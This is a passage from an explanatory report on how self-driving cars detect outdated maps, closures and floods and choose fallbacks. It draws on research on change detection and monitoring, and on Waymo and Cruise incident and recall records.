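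No threshold helps if the change produces no surprising observation, as with the ramp signs that Waymo's cars missed in Phoenix. If a car's software registers a match whether the ramp is open or closed, *f*₀ and *f*₁ are identical. Every observation then adds zero, *D* is zero, and the expected delay is infinite. The car has to rely on the age of the fact, a message from outside or a more general sign of trouble.

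### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Many of the monitors that researchers build for driverless cars instead check whether the current input resembles the software's training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes detectors that continuously compare new inputs with the training data, and gives a new road layout as an example of a change in the environment.

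A detector that flags images unlike its training data can miss an expired premise, because a ramp closed by ordinary cones may look like thousands of training images. It may also flag a carnival float on an open road, even though the route is fine. Many of these detectors evaluate each frame separately, as the old control charts did with each measurement, so they can miss a problem that is slight in every frame.

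Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine the two fields. Their monitor compares the car's predictions of where other road users would go with where they went, and feeds the errors into a cumulative sum test. Prediction errors are normally small on a quiet highway and large at a busy junction, so no single threshold suits both. The monitor uses each error to estimate which condition applies, and has a separate score and threshold for each condition.

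Guo and Su tested the monitor on two prediction models and three sets of recorded traffic, altering the recorded paths from a known moment. In simulations where the two conditions alternated much as they do in real traffic, the average detection delay was 11.2 time steps, compared with 18.7 for a single cumulative sum test, and false alarms were rarer. When the condition never changed, the improvement was only 4%. The monitor took 8.2 steps to detect a change when they gave it the exact distribution of errors after the change, and 12.4 when they gave it no information about that distribution.

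A car usually can't know in advance what a change will look like. Flynn and Yoo's version of the test replaces *f*₁ with a stock of normal observations and measures how far new ones differ from them. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) extends this approach to driving. Its monitor takes prediction errors in blocks of 50 and pairs each error with the one before it, so it can detect a change in how errors follow each other even when their overall sizes look normal. This addresses both dependence and slow drift; slow drift was the hardest case for most of the older methods the paper compared.

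To test the new monitor, Guo and Su shifted recorded paths by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. It cut detection delay by 15% to 35% compared with earlier methods at similar false alarm rates. But when they set it to catch 95% of the altered cases, it also flagged 24% of the normal ones on highway data and 39% in dense city traffic. The best earlier method flagged 36% and 51%.

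Those rates are much too high for cancelling a route, though such a monitor could reasonably prompt a car to slow down. It also can't fully score a three-second forecast until three seconds later. Neither study tested closures. If drivers near a coned-off ramp brake and merge in ways the car didn't predict, the monitor might well react, but it would not identify the ramp as the cause. On an empty freeway, it would have no other drivers' paths to predict, and so no errors to add up.

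## Detecting that a map no longer matches the road

The tests in the last section need a stream of observations that either match the prior map or contradict it. This stream is hard to produce because a map stores lines and labels while a camera returns pixels, so a car can't compare them directly. Map changes, or differences between the prior map and the road that arose after surveyors made the map, are also so rare that researchers have struggled to collect enough of them to train or test a detector.

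### What the map contains and how it can mislead

Lambert and Hays (2022) released maps of six American cities with *Trust, but Verify*. For each lane, the maps give the left and right edges as three-dimensional lines, the colour and pattern of the paint, whether the lane is for cars or bicycles, and which lanes lead into and out of it. Other layers show pedestrian crossings, the area a car can physically drive on, and the height of the ground every 30 centimetres. A car can use such a map to determine where the lanes go beyond the range of its sensors and behind the truck in front.

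The more details a map stores, the faster it becomes outdated, according to KIT's German research project *Automatic Verification of High Precision Maps for Highly Automated Driving*.

An outdated map can lead a car to detect a lane line that is no longer there. Suppose the car's software puts the odds that a line is still in place at 999 to 1. The camera then returns an image that is 20 times as likely if the line has been removed as if it is still there. The odds fall to about 50 to 1, so the software still gives the line a 98% chance of existing. That is reasonable after one image of one line. But a planner that treats the map as certain gives the line a probability of 1, which no amount of camera evidence can lower.

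If engineers feed the map into the same network that interprets the camera images, the lane line that the network reports may come partly from the map. A car that compares this output with the map will probably find a match, but it will have counted the map's evidence twice.

*ArgoTweak* (Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. The network had to produce an up-to-date map from camera images and an older map. On a standard accuracy score out of 100, it got 39.4 without the old map and 77.7 with it. A version that also had to label each element as changed or unchanged scored 79.0 on the unchanged elements and only 14.7 on the changed ones. The score on changed elements is low partly because the network had to get both the label and the new shape right. Still, most of the benefit of the old map evidently came from copying the parts that were still correct.

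### Methods of comparison

One approach is to draw the map as the camera would see it and compare the drawing with the photograph. *HD Map Change Detection with Cross-Domain Deep Metric Learning* (Heo, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes a system that uses the car's estimated position to project the map's markings onto a blank image. A neural network turns the drawing and the photograph into lists of numbers, and is trained to make these lists close together when the map is right and far apart when it is wrong. A large distance therefore indicates a change, and another component locates it in the image.

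Comparing a drawing with a photograph is difficult because a correct drawing looks much more like an incorrect drawing than like the photograph. Heo and colleagues dealt with this by training two networks against each other. One is trained to classify whether a list of numbers came from a drawing or a photograph, and the other is trained to produce lists that the first can't classify, which leaves mainly the road layout to compare.

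NAVER Labs' *HD Map Change Detection Technology on Roads Using Deep Learning* (2020) and *Diff-Net* (2021) both compare camera images with a drawing of the map. The NAVER paper describes two common causes of false alarms. Other cars cover markings, which then seem to have vanished, and errors in the car's estimated position shift the drawing. If the estimated heading is off by one degree, a marking 50 metres ahead is drawn nearly 90 centimetres to the side. The team trained the network to ignore hidden areas and added random position errors to the training data.

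A car can also keep a running probability that each map element still exists, and update it on every pass. *FOCUS* (2026) does this for objects in a simulated warehouse that a robot visits repeatedly. For each object, it calculates

*L* = log(*P*(changed) ÷ *P*(unchanged)),

and declares a change when *L* crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, the robot first drives around while nothing changes, and the software records the highest score that each object reaches. If the designer accepts false alarms on 1% of objects, the threshold goes at the level that 99% of them never reached.

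Unlike the usual threshold for the cumulative sum test, this one allows for several bad readings in a row, because the highest scores from the trial runs already reflect them. The threshold may not hold in conditions those runs didn't cover, so a city street would need trials in rain, snow and low sun. Once *FOCUS* declares that an object has changed, it also never marks it as unchanged again. That may suit a warehouse shelf, but a car following the same rule would keep avoiding a coned-off lane after it reopened.

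A more ambitious method builds a fresh map as the car drives and compares it with the stored one. *Driver2Map* (2026) builds a detailed map from a car's cameras, an ordinary navigation map and a satellite image. The satellite image adds detail, but it is also an old record and may show the same removed lane as the stored map. Any mistake in the fresh map can also look like a change in the road. Wild, Ericson and colleagues (2024), in *ExelMap*, judged that maps built this way were not yet good enough for safe deployment. They also found that many change detectors could not identify which element had changed, information a planner needs to decide whether its route is affected.

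An outdated map can cause a car to misjudge its own position as well as its surroundings. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts map elements into those that match the old map, those that are out of date and those that are new. The car then ignores the outdated elements when it estimates its position, which reduced its average sideways error from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

The last method pools evidence from many cars. Lambert and Hays describe a 2019 system by Pannen and colleagues in which each car estimated its position in two ways. One estimate combined satellite positioning with the car's measured motion. The other combined the measured motion with the lane lines and road edges detected by the camera. If the map is right, the two estimates should agree, so a disagreement is evidence that the road has changed. A set of simple classifiers used this evidence to estimate the probability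 of a change. The following year, Pannen and colleagues divided the map into short stretches of road and combined the results from all the cars that had driven each stretch. When the combined probability for a stretch passed a threshold, the system triggered an update for that stretch only.

### Tests on real changes

Heo and colleagues tested their detector on a city-scale dataset, but Lambert and Hays point out that the changes in it were artificial. To collect real ones, they searched thousands of hours of driving by a test fleet over more than nine months. They found just over 200 recordings with a real change, with an average length of less than a minute. *M3TR* (2024) still called this the largest public dataset of real map changes.

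There were so few examples that they were more useful for testing than for training, so Lambert and Hays trained their models on correct maps that a program had altered, for example by deleting a crossing, changing the colour of a lane line or adding a bicycle lane. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of changed scenes a model detected and the share of unchanged scenes it correctly classified as unchanged, so guessing scores 50%.

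The models did well on artificial changes and much worse on real ones. A model that used a view from above scored 91% on artificial changes and 67% on real ones. One that used the front camera fell from 84% to 72%, even counting only changes the camera could see.

A control test by Lambert and Hays suggests a reason. They also trained a model on the map alone, with no sensor data, and it scored 84% on the artificial changes and 54% on the real ones. It had presumably learned to recognise maps edited by a program from patterns that real road layouts rarely have, such as lopsided arrangements of crossings. The models with cameras could have relied on the same patterns.

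More realistic training examples help with this problem. Wild and colleagues altered maps by hand to resemble the changes road authorities make. A model trained on these changes lost 3.5 points of accuracy when it moved to real ones, while a model trained on program-made changes lost 36. Accuracy on the hand-made changes is therefore a much better guide to real performance. The two drops don't measure how many more real changes one model caught than the other, because each model started from its own validation set and the hand-made set may have been harder.

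| Detector | Real changes in the test | Changed scenes caught | Unchanged scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Hays, best model | Lanes and crossings visible to the front camera | 72% | 26% |
| Lambert and Hays, as retested by Du and colleagues | Crossings added or removed | 40% | 32% |
| Du and colleagues | Crossings added or removed | 49% | 34% |

The first row isn't comparable with the other two because the tests differ. On crossings, Du and colleagues improved the average accuracy from 54.1% to 57.4%, which is still not far above guessing.

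Even the best of these detectors would give a fleet far too many false alarms. Lambert and Hays estimated that a car entering a 30-metre square of a mapped city has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of finding that the lanes or crossings there have changed. If a car applied their best model once to each square, only about one flag in 6,500 would mark a real change. They concluded that the models were far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

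Updating maps on a company's own computers has gone better. *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that AutoNavi Map, a Chinese navigation service, uses for 16 million kilometres of road. Other software supplies the lines of the roads and lanes. The system works out how roads connect inside junctions, where lanes merge or split, and on which side of a lane line a car may drive. Staff used to check every result and now check 3% to 7%, depending on the task. The company now updates its maps hourly instead of weekly.

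In random checks over two months, 98.4% of the junctions were completely correct. At that rate, about 38,000 of the country's 2.31 million junctions would contain an error. The map is updated hourly, but a change can take longer to appear because somebody first has to drive past and record it. If the software that draws the lines misses a new lane, the later steps can't add it.

*SceneEdited* (2025), a dataset of over 800 scenes for testing map updates, emphasises that detecting a change and updating the map are separate tasks. Detecting a change is often enough for a car to stop relying on a mapped lane, but to drive through the new layout, the car also needs to know where the lanes go now.

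### Pooling reports from several cars

Suppose one lane marking in 1,000 has changed, and a detector catches 90% of changes but wrongly flags 5% of unchanged markings. Among a million markings, 1,000 have changed, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 unchanged ones. So about 1.8% of the flagged markings (900 of 50,850) have changed.

A second car's report helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first car's. A flag is 18 times as likely for a changed marking as for an unchanged one (0.90 ÷ 0.05), so each report multiplies the odds by 18:

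| Independent reports | Odds of a change | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 18 to 999 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 324 to 999 | 24% |
| 3 | 5,832 to 999 | 85% |

The company also has to count the cars that passed without flagging a change. Each such pass multiplies the odds of a change by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about a ninth. If three cars pass and two flag the marking, the probability that it changed is 3.3%, compared with 24% if the company counts only the two flags. A system that collects only reports of changes will therefore order far too many updates on busy streets, where false flags accumulate fastest.

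The bigger problem is that cars in one fleet usually run the same model, so their errors aren't independent. If faint traces of old paint confuse one car's software, they will probably confuse the next car's too. Suppose 1% of unchanged markings always trigger a false flag, and the detector flags the rest at random often enough to bring the overall false-flag rate to 5%. Two reports then give a 6.5% probability that the marking has changed, and three give 6.8%. The third report adds almost nothing because most of the unchanged markings still under suspicion after two reports are ones that every car flags.

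In the extreme case, all the cars flag the same markings, and the probability stays at 1.8% however many reports arrive. It is just as harmful if the cars all miss the same change, because when a thousand cars report nothing, the company may take that as strong evidence that the map is right.

Reports are more valuable when the passes differ. Cars are less likely to repeat a mistake if they approach from the opposite direction, drive at another time of day, use different sensors or belong to another company. Having a person look at the images is an even better check. If that person finds that a marking is fine, the company can also record it as one the model tends to misread.

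Pooling several passes also improves the map itself. On straight roads, Du and colleagues' maps scored 45.6 after the second pass and 57.6 after the third, compared with 39.9 for the best single-pass method. On turns, their maps scored 55.4 after the third pass, compared with 28.0. Du and colleagues had only 15 groups of overlapping recordings, so the exact figures could easily change with more data.

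However, pooling reports can't protect the first cars to reach a change. If one car passes every 20 minutes, a system that waits for three reports can't update the map until at least 40 minutes after the first. Until then, each car has to rely on what it can detect itself, and a closure that lasts one night may be over before the map shows it.

### Temporary layouts and planned closures

Lambert and Hays left out temporary changes such as cones, barriers and closed lanes because they thought the car's object detectors should handle them. Research that relies on their data also omits these changes, so it doesn't cover any of the closed-lane entries described earlier.

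Separate research covers work zones. The largest dataset that *WorkDrive* (2026) describes has 4,375 videos from 18 cities. *WZPlanner* (2026) uses sensor data to predict the lanes, the edge of the work zone and a path. It treats the edge as separate from the painted lines because the two may not match. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026) adds recordings of how people drive through these zones.

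Most work-zone detectors judge one image at a time, according to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026). They can detect construction objects, but not whether the car is approaching the zone, entering it, driving through it or leaving. A planner needs that distinction because the right response to cones ahead may be to change lanes, whereas a car already behind the cones should slow down and find a safe way out.

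A road agency usually knows about a planned closure before any car arrives, as with the zones that Waymo's cars entered in Phoenix. American agencies can publish such closures for mapping companies and driverless cars in a common format called the Work Zone Data Exchange. According to U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*, many agencies already had the information, but the lack of a common standard made it difficult and costly for outsiders to use. States also used different words, and AASHTO Journal, which covers state transport departments, mentions the use of "blocked" for a closed lane as a source of confusion.

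Participation is voluntary. The federal registry had 40 active feeds in June 2026, according to U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). Ten were new or updated since July 2025, including ones from Michigan, Illinois and Oregon. Some feeds cover only a county or a toll road, so the total is not the number of states covered. The department's list includes Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, and the Bay Area's transportation commission. Both regions where Waymo's cars entered closures in the spring therefore had feeds, but it isn't public whether the feeds listed those closures or whether Waymo used the data.

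According to U.S. DOT's *Work Zone Data Feed Registry*, the department removes feeds that have been offline for a long time or whose data is significantly out of date. The Volpe Center, a federal research centre that oversees the registry, uses a dashboard to check the feeds for faults but gives no error rate for them. Neither check would necessarily catch a feed that is online and up to date but gives the wrong ramp.

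Errors can enter a work-zone feed when the crew sets up the zone. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), a review, describes staff driving past in the nearest open lane, recording where the zone starts and ends with an accurate GPS device, and uploading the result later. If the crew then moves the cones, the feed is wrong until somebody records the zone again. Arrow boards that transmit their own position, which researchers tested in Iowa, reduce this problem because the signal moves with the equipment. The feed can also be wrong because a crew cancels a planned closure for rain or finishes late.

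A car should treat a ramp listed as closed differently from an unlisted one. Suppose one ramp in 1,000 is closed on a given night, the feed lists 80% of closures, and a quarter of its listings are false. A listed ramp then has a 75% chance of being closed, so the car should plan another route. An unlisted ramp still has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being closed.

If the car uses that lower figure as its starting point, it needs five times as much evidence to conclude that an unlisted ramp is closed. With the detector from the last section, this takes an extra 1.4 seconds, or 41 metres at freeway speed. It is safer to raise the estimated probability of closure when a ramp is listed and leave it unchanged when the ramp is not, especially where no agency publishes a feed.

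The Exchange also can't list an emergency closure in advance. The Volpe Center was preparing separate formats for incidents and weather and expected to publish them in autumn 2026.

### Driving with or without a detailed map

Developers disagree about whether self-driving cars should rely on detailed maps. Waymo maps its streets in advance, while Tesla has long argued against depending on such maps.

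The best argument against detailed maps is that a car needs to drive safely when its map is wrong, and a car that can do that may not need the map. Maps are also expensive. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people marking up roads by hand to the centimetre. It also says that reliably detecting every local change remains an open problem. A map can also make the car's perception worse. *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025) reports that existing models that receive a detailed map tend to rely on it too much, and that their performance drops when it is imperfect.

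The best argument for maps is that no sensor can see through a truck or around a bend, but an earlier visit may have recorded what is there. *Uni-PrevPredMap* acknowledges that maps built while driving get worse when other vehicles block the view or the road extends beyond visual range. The strongest numerical evidence for maps is the increase from 39.4 to 77.7 that Wild and colleagues measured, along with the gains from repeated passes in *RTMap*.

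Those numbers make the case for maps look stronger than it is. They measure how well a network redraws a map, not how well a car drives, and Wild and colleagues used only cameras and a 50-metre square around the car. An old map also gets a high score mainly because most of it is still correct. Lambert and Hays estimate that a car would meet a changed square only about once every 540 kilometres of city driving. An old map is therefore very useful on average, but a network tends to rely on it even in the few places where it is wrong. Settling the dispute would require a comparison of both kinds of car on the same roads with the same closures, and nobody seems to have published one.

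Recent research mostly tries to use the map without depending on it. *Uni-PrevPredMap* trains its model under three conditions: with no earlier information, with its own recent predictions, and with those predictions plus an imperfect map. The model therefore has to learn to work without the map. Lambert and Hays had already found that randomly withholding the map or the labels of the camera image during training raised accuracy in change detection by about a point. *Mind the map!* (2023) trains on a mixture of correct maps and heavily altered ones, because much of a real map stays the same for years.

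Another option is to use a simpler map, which has less in it to go out of date. *SDTagNet* (2025) uses ordinary navigation maps, including their text labels, to help a car build its own detailed map. It improved on earlier methods that used such maps by up to 20% on one dataset and 35% on another, with the largest gains far from the car.

The evidence favours keeping a detailed map but storing a date and a probability with each element, so that the car can stop relying on one lane without discarding the rest. Giving up detailed maps wouldn't have solved the problem in Phoenix, because the car would still have needed a navigation map to choose its route, and that map would also have shown the ramps as open. The painted lines in a coned-off lane still mark it as an ordinary lane, so a car has to recognise the cones and signs whether or not it has a detailed map.

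## When a change is noticed but the plan continues

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to get through, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, and better detection would not have saved it.

The car had detected a mismatch and linked it to the right premise, that the lane ahead was passable. It failed at the third of the four steps, deciding whether the plan was still valid.

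### Slowing down for a flood

The recall covered 3,791 cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. One plausible explanation is that the software heavily penalized stopping in a lane on a fast road because stopping there is usually dangerous. The car could probably have stopped in time if it detected the water early enough, since braking from 40 mph at 4 metres per second squared takes about 40 metres.

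Slowing works well for cones, which become clearer as the car approaches. It helps less with muddy water, because the danger depends on the depth and the car's sensors mostly detect the surface. At ten metres, the car's estimate of the depth may be little better than it was at 40. A planner that slows the car at a low probability of danger and stops it at a high one should therefore also stop it at the water's edge if the probability is still somewhere in between.

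Waymo's interim remedy avoided the problem by keeping cars away from the water. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and in places where fast roads had a higher risk of flooding. This was quick and needed no new driving software, but it relied on Waymo's ability to predict where roads would flood. Every affected car had received the interim remedy by 20 April, but according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), another car got stranded in Atlanta after a downpour in May.

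Before Waymo reopened its San Antonio service to passengers in September, it adjusted its alerts to react quickly to heavy rain. It also updated the software to detect floodwater better and change course. Changing course is the more important improvement because the April car had detected the water.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and moved off again

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the school bus cases. The cars correctly stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but then drove on before the bus had turned off the lights or pulled in the arm.

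Waymo's software includes features that stop its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, passing the school bus while children might be crossing.

These features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. It appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way. The update to one component thus changed which of two rules took precedence in another. Engineers who tested the predictions only for accuracy in ordinary traffic could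 easily have missed this.

The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, while investigating a rise in such events, its engineers found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all received between 25 September and 14 November. There were no collisions. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 cars that already had the new software. That software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

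The Austin school district had documented 19 passes, five of them after Waymo assured it that updates would solve the problem, The Robot Report noted. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals, an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix may have worked as intended, because the car waited for an answer. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*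 (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the remedy, covering 2,895 cars. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. According to NHTSA's filing, "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden.

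Without the total, "a majority" is hard to interpret. The faulty release had been in broad use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished installing the fix, whereas the following months included most of a school year. Most incidents would probably have come after the fix whether it had done nothing or cut the weekly rate by half. The later incidents do show that the fix didn't end the problem, though some may have had other causes, as the one in January did.

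*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a stopped school bus without being cited, as happened in the first known event, in September 2025.

### Suspending the rules that a change undermines

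In the failures behind both recalls, a rule that works in ordinary conditions took priority over evidence that conditions were not ordinary. This is an inference in the flood case, because Waymo gave no cause. The cars that drove between cones on 18 May may have failed in the same way, by giving other freeway hazards priority over the closure.

One remedy is to attach premises to rules as well as plans. The rule "Don't hold up a bus" depends on the premise that the bus is trying to move. Flashing red lights and an extended stop arm are strong evidence that it isn't, so once a car detects them, the rule is no longer a reason to drive on. If the software only weighs the rule against the duty to wait, the car can still drive on.

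Suppose a car's planner assigns a penalty of 50 to blocking a bus and 40 to passing one that is loading children. The car drives on because passing has the lower penalty. If the planner instead multiplies each penalty by the probability that its premise holds, and it is 95% sure that the bus is loading, the penalty for blocking falls to 2.5 (5% of 50) and the penalty for passing falls to 38 (95% of 40), so the car stays where it is.

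The car should do this separately for each premise, because a change usually undermines only some of its rules:

| Rule | What it assumes | After the bus turns on its red lights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep up with the traffic | The lane is open to traffic | Suspended |
| Don't hold up a bus | The bus is trying to move | Suspended for this bus |
| Make way for an ambulance | The ambulance needs this lane | Still applies |
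| Don't hit anyone | Nothing that the lights affect | Still applies |

In the flooded road example, the premise that the lane is passable has expired. This suspends the rule to keep moving, but the rule to avoid surprising the driver behind still applies, so the car should brake early and turn on its hazard lights.

Suspending rules removes conflicts in which one side no longer has a basis, but other conflicts remain. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting for a school bus, both duties still apply and the planner has to rank them. According to the filing, Waymo's fix changed the ranking between moving out of the way and waiting for a bus. A planner with 20 rules has 190 pairs of rules, and engineers are unlikely to foresee every pair that could conflict. Listing what each rule assumes is a smaller job, although, as McCarthy's rowing boat shows, the lists will never be complete.

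The main objection to any such override is that it can be triggered by mistake, so each one that engineers add is another thing that can go wrong. A long puddle may look like a flood, or the lights on a parked bus may be faulty. If the car suspends "keep moving" every time, it will add to cities' complaints about robotaxis that freeze. In the school bus defect, a bad prediction triggered the exception that lets a car stop waiting in order to get out of the way of a priority vehicle.

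This objection is right, but it applies more strongly to overrides that make a car move, such as an officer's signal to go. These should require more evidence than overrides that hold the car still. An override should also end when the evidence for it does. A car waiting for a bus can go once the lights are off and the arm is in, but if the bus has broken down with its lights flashing, the car needs another way to decide whether to go, such as asking a person.

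### Stopping has premises too

A car that gives up its plan needs a fallback, and engineers often call the aim of this fallback a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the SAE standard for levels of driving automation. The 2021 version defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or an automated driving system may bring a vehicle, after performing the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

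Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, doesn't have to involve the least possible risk, and that the standard disclaims any role in setting safety requirements. The definition also doesn't specify where the car should stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British vocabulary of automated driving, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might steer to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might have to halt at once.

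To address whether a car stopped in a live traffic lane can be in a minimal risk condition, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022) proposed dividing the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best the car can reach given all its current limits, including those of its driving software and sensors. The *expected* condition ignores the limits of the automated driving system, and normally means stopping outside the traffic lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane meets both standards. If a deer destroys the sensors the car needs to find the shoulder, stopping in the lane may meet the attainable standard, but the automated driving system has still failed.

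Without this distinction, a developer could build a car that can only stop where it is, call every stop a minimal risk condition, and never record a failure.

Stopping depends on at least two premises: that the place is safe to stop in, and that nobody else needs the road. The first is false on a level crossing and may soon become false on a road beside rising water. The second was false in Austin, where the ambulance needed the street. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). If they stopped because they detected the water, they avoided the mistake made in San Antonio but became obstacles.

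### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise vehicle made a serious collision worse by pulling over, which is meant to keep it from blocking the road. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mostly about what the company had told regulators, along with a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

A Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing Market Street in San Francisco side by side. A woman crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal had paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, the Cruise car started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

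Before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predictions of their paths were already consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way. After the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph, before it braked.

The software detected its own car's collision but got the location of the impact wrong. It located impacts using tracking data from just before contact. At that point, the lidar sensors used for this could detect little of the woman except a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the car's side. It therefore treated the impact as a side collision, which triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered.

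The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another. The expired premise was that the car could move without first finding out what was around and underneath it. The wrong impact position was a sensing error and the wrong label was a map error, so neither was strictly an expired premise.

Exponent concluded that the failure to classify the woman consistently as a pedestrian played no part in the decision to pull over. After a collision, Cruise's software treated any object as a possible pedestrian unless it was a motor vehicle or something similarly large, and after a side impact it pulled over even when it might have hit a person.

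The car stopped for good because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. This is the kind of general warning sign discussed earlier, and it worked even though the software never detected that a woman was under the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, and shouldn't move until it has established where every vulnerable person nearby is. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman also speculates that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design a car that moved so soon. If he is right, pressure to fix one kind of failure contributed to another.

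Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. According to the company's description of the defect, quoted by NHTSA, a car might try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary."

### Comparing the fallbacks

Every fallback is a short plan with premises of its own:

| Fallback | What it assumes | A case where this failed |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | The danger is smaller at low speed, or the car will learn enough before it arrives | San Antonio flood, April 2026 |
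| Stopping in the lane | Drivers behind can react, the place will stay safe, and nobody needs the lane | Blocked ambulance in Austin, March 2026 |
| Retreating, by pulling over or turning back | The path is clear, the car knows its position, and the destination is safer | Cruise collision, October 2023 |
| Handing the decision to a person | The car can wait safely, and the person answers correctly and in time | Austin school bus, January 2026 |

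The event that ends the original plan often also undermines one of the fallbacks. A collision can leave a person underneath the car, where its sensors have a poor view, while the software is choosing whether to pull over. A flood that blocks the road ahead may also be spreading across the road behind. The car therefore can't rely on a fixed order of fallbacks and has to check their premises against what it knows after the change.

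Slowing is usually the best first response because it is easy to reverse and leaves more time to choose. Whether to stop or retreat then depends on how quickly each could do harm. Blocking a lane does a little harm every second, unless somebody urgently needs the road, while moving may do great harm at once. Suppose that blocking the lane does 0.02 units of harm a second and dragging a person does 1,000. If the software estimates only a 1% chance that somebody is under the car, the expected harm from moving is 10 units. The car could block the lane for 500 seconds before doing that much harm. In those eight minutes, remote staff could connect, look at the cameras and call an ambulance.

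Different circumstances can reverse the answer. If an ambulance is waiting behind the car, the penalty for standing still may be 1 unit a second, and the car should move much sooner if it can establish that the way is clear. If the car is on a level crossing and a train is approaching, it should leave immediately, even if that means breaking a traffic rule.

A stopped car therefore has to keep checking whether the premises of its stop still hold. When it stops on an empty street at two in the morning, perhaps nobody needs the lane. If an ambulance turns into the street eight minutes later, that premise has expired.

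## When the agent should ask a human

A stopped car that can't tell whether the premises of its plan still hold can ask a person. This works well when the person can see at a glance what is ambiguous to the software, such as which lane a row of cones closes. But the car has to send the question, somebody has to be free to answer it, and the answer has to be right and still true by the time the car moves.

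### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent questions about remote assistance to seven American developers of driverless vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compared the remote assistance staff for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's reply rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's remote staff, whom it calls agents, take a request from any car that sends one, usually answer within seconds, and return to a pool to wait for the next.

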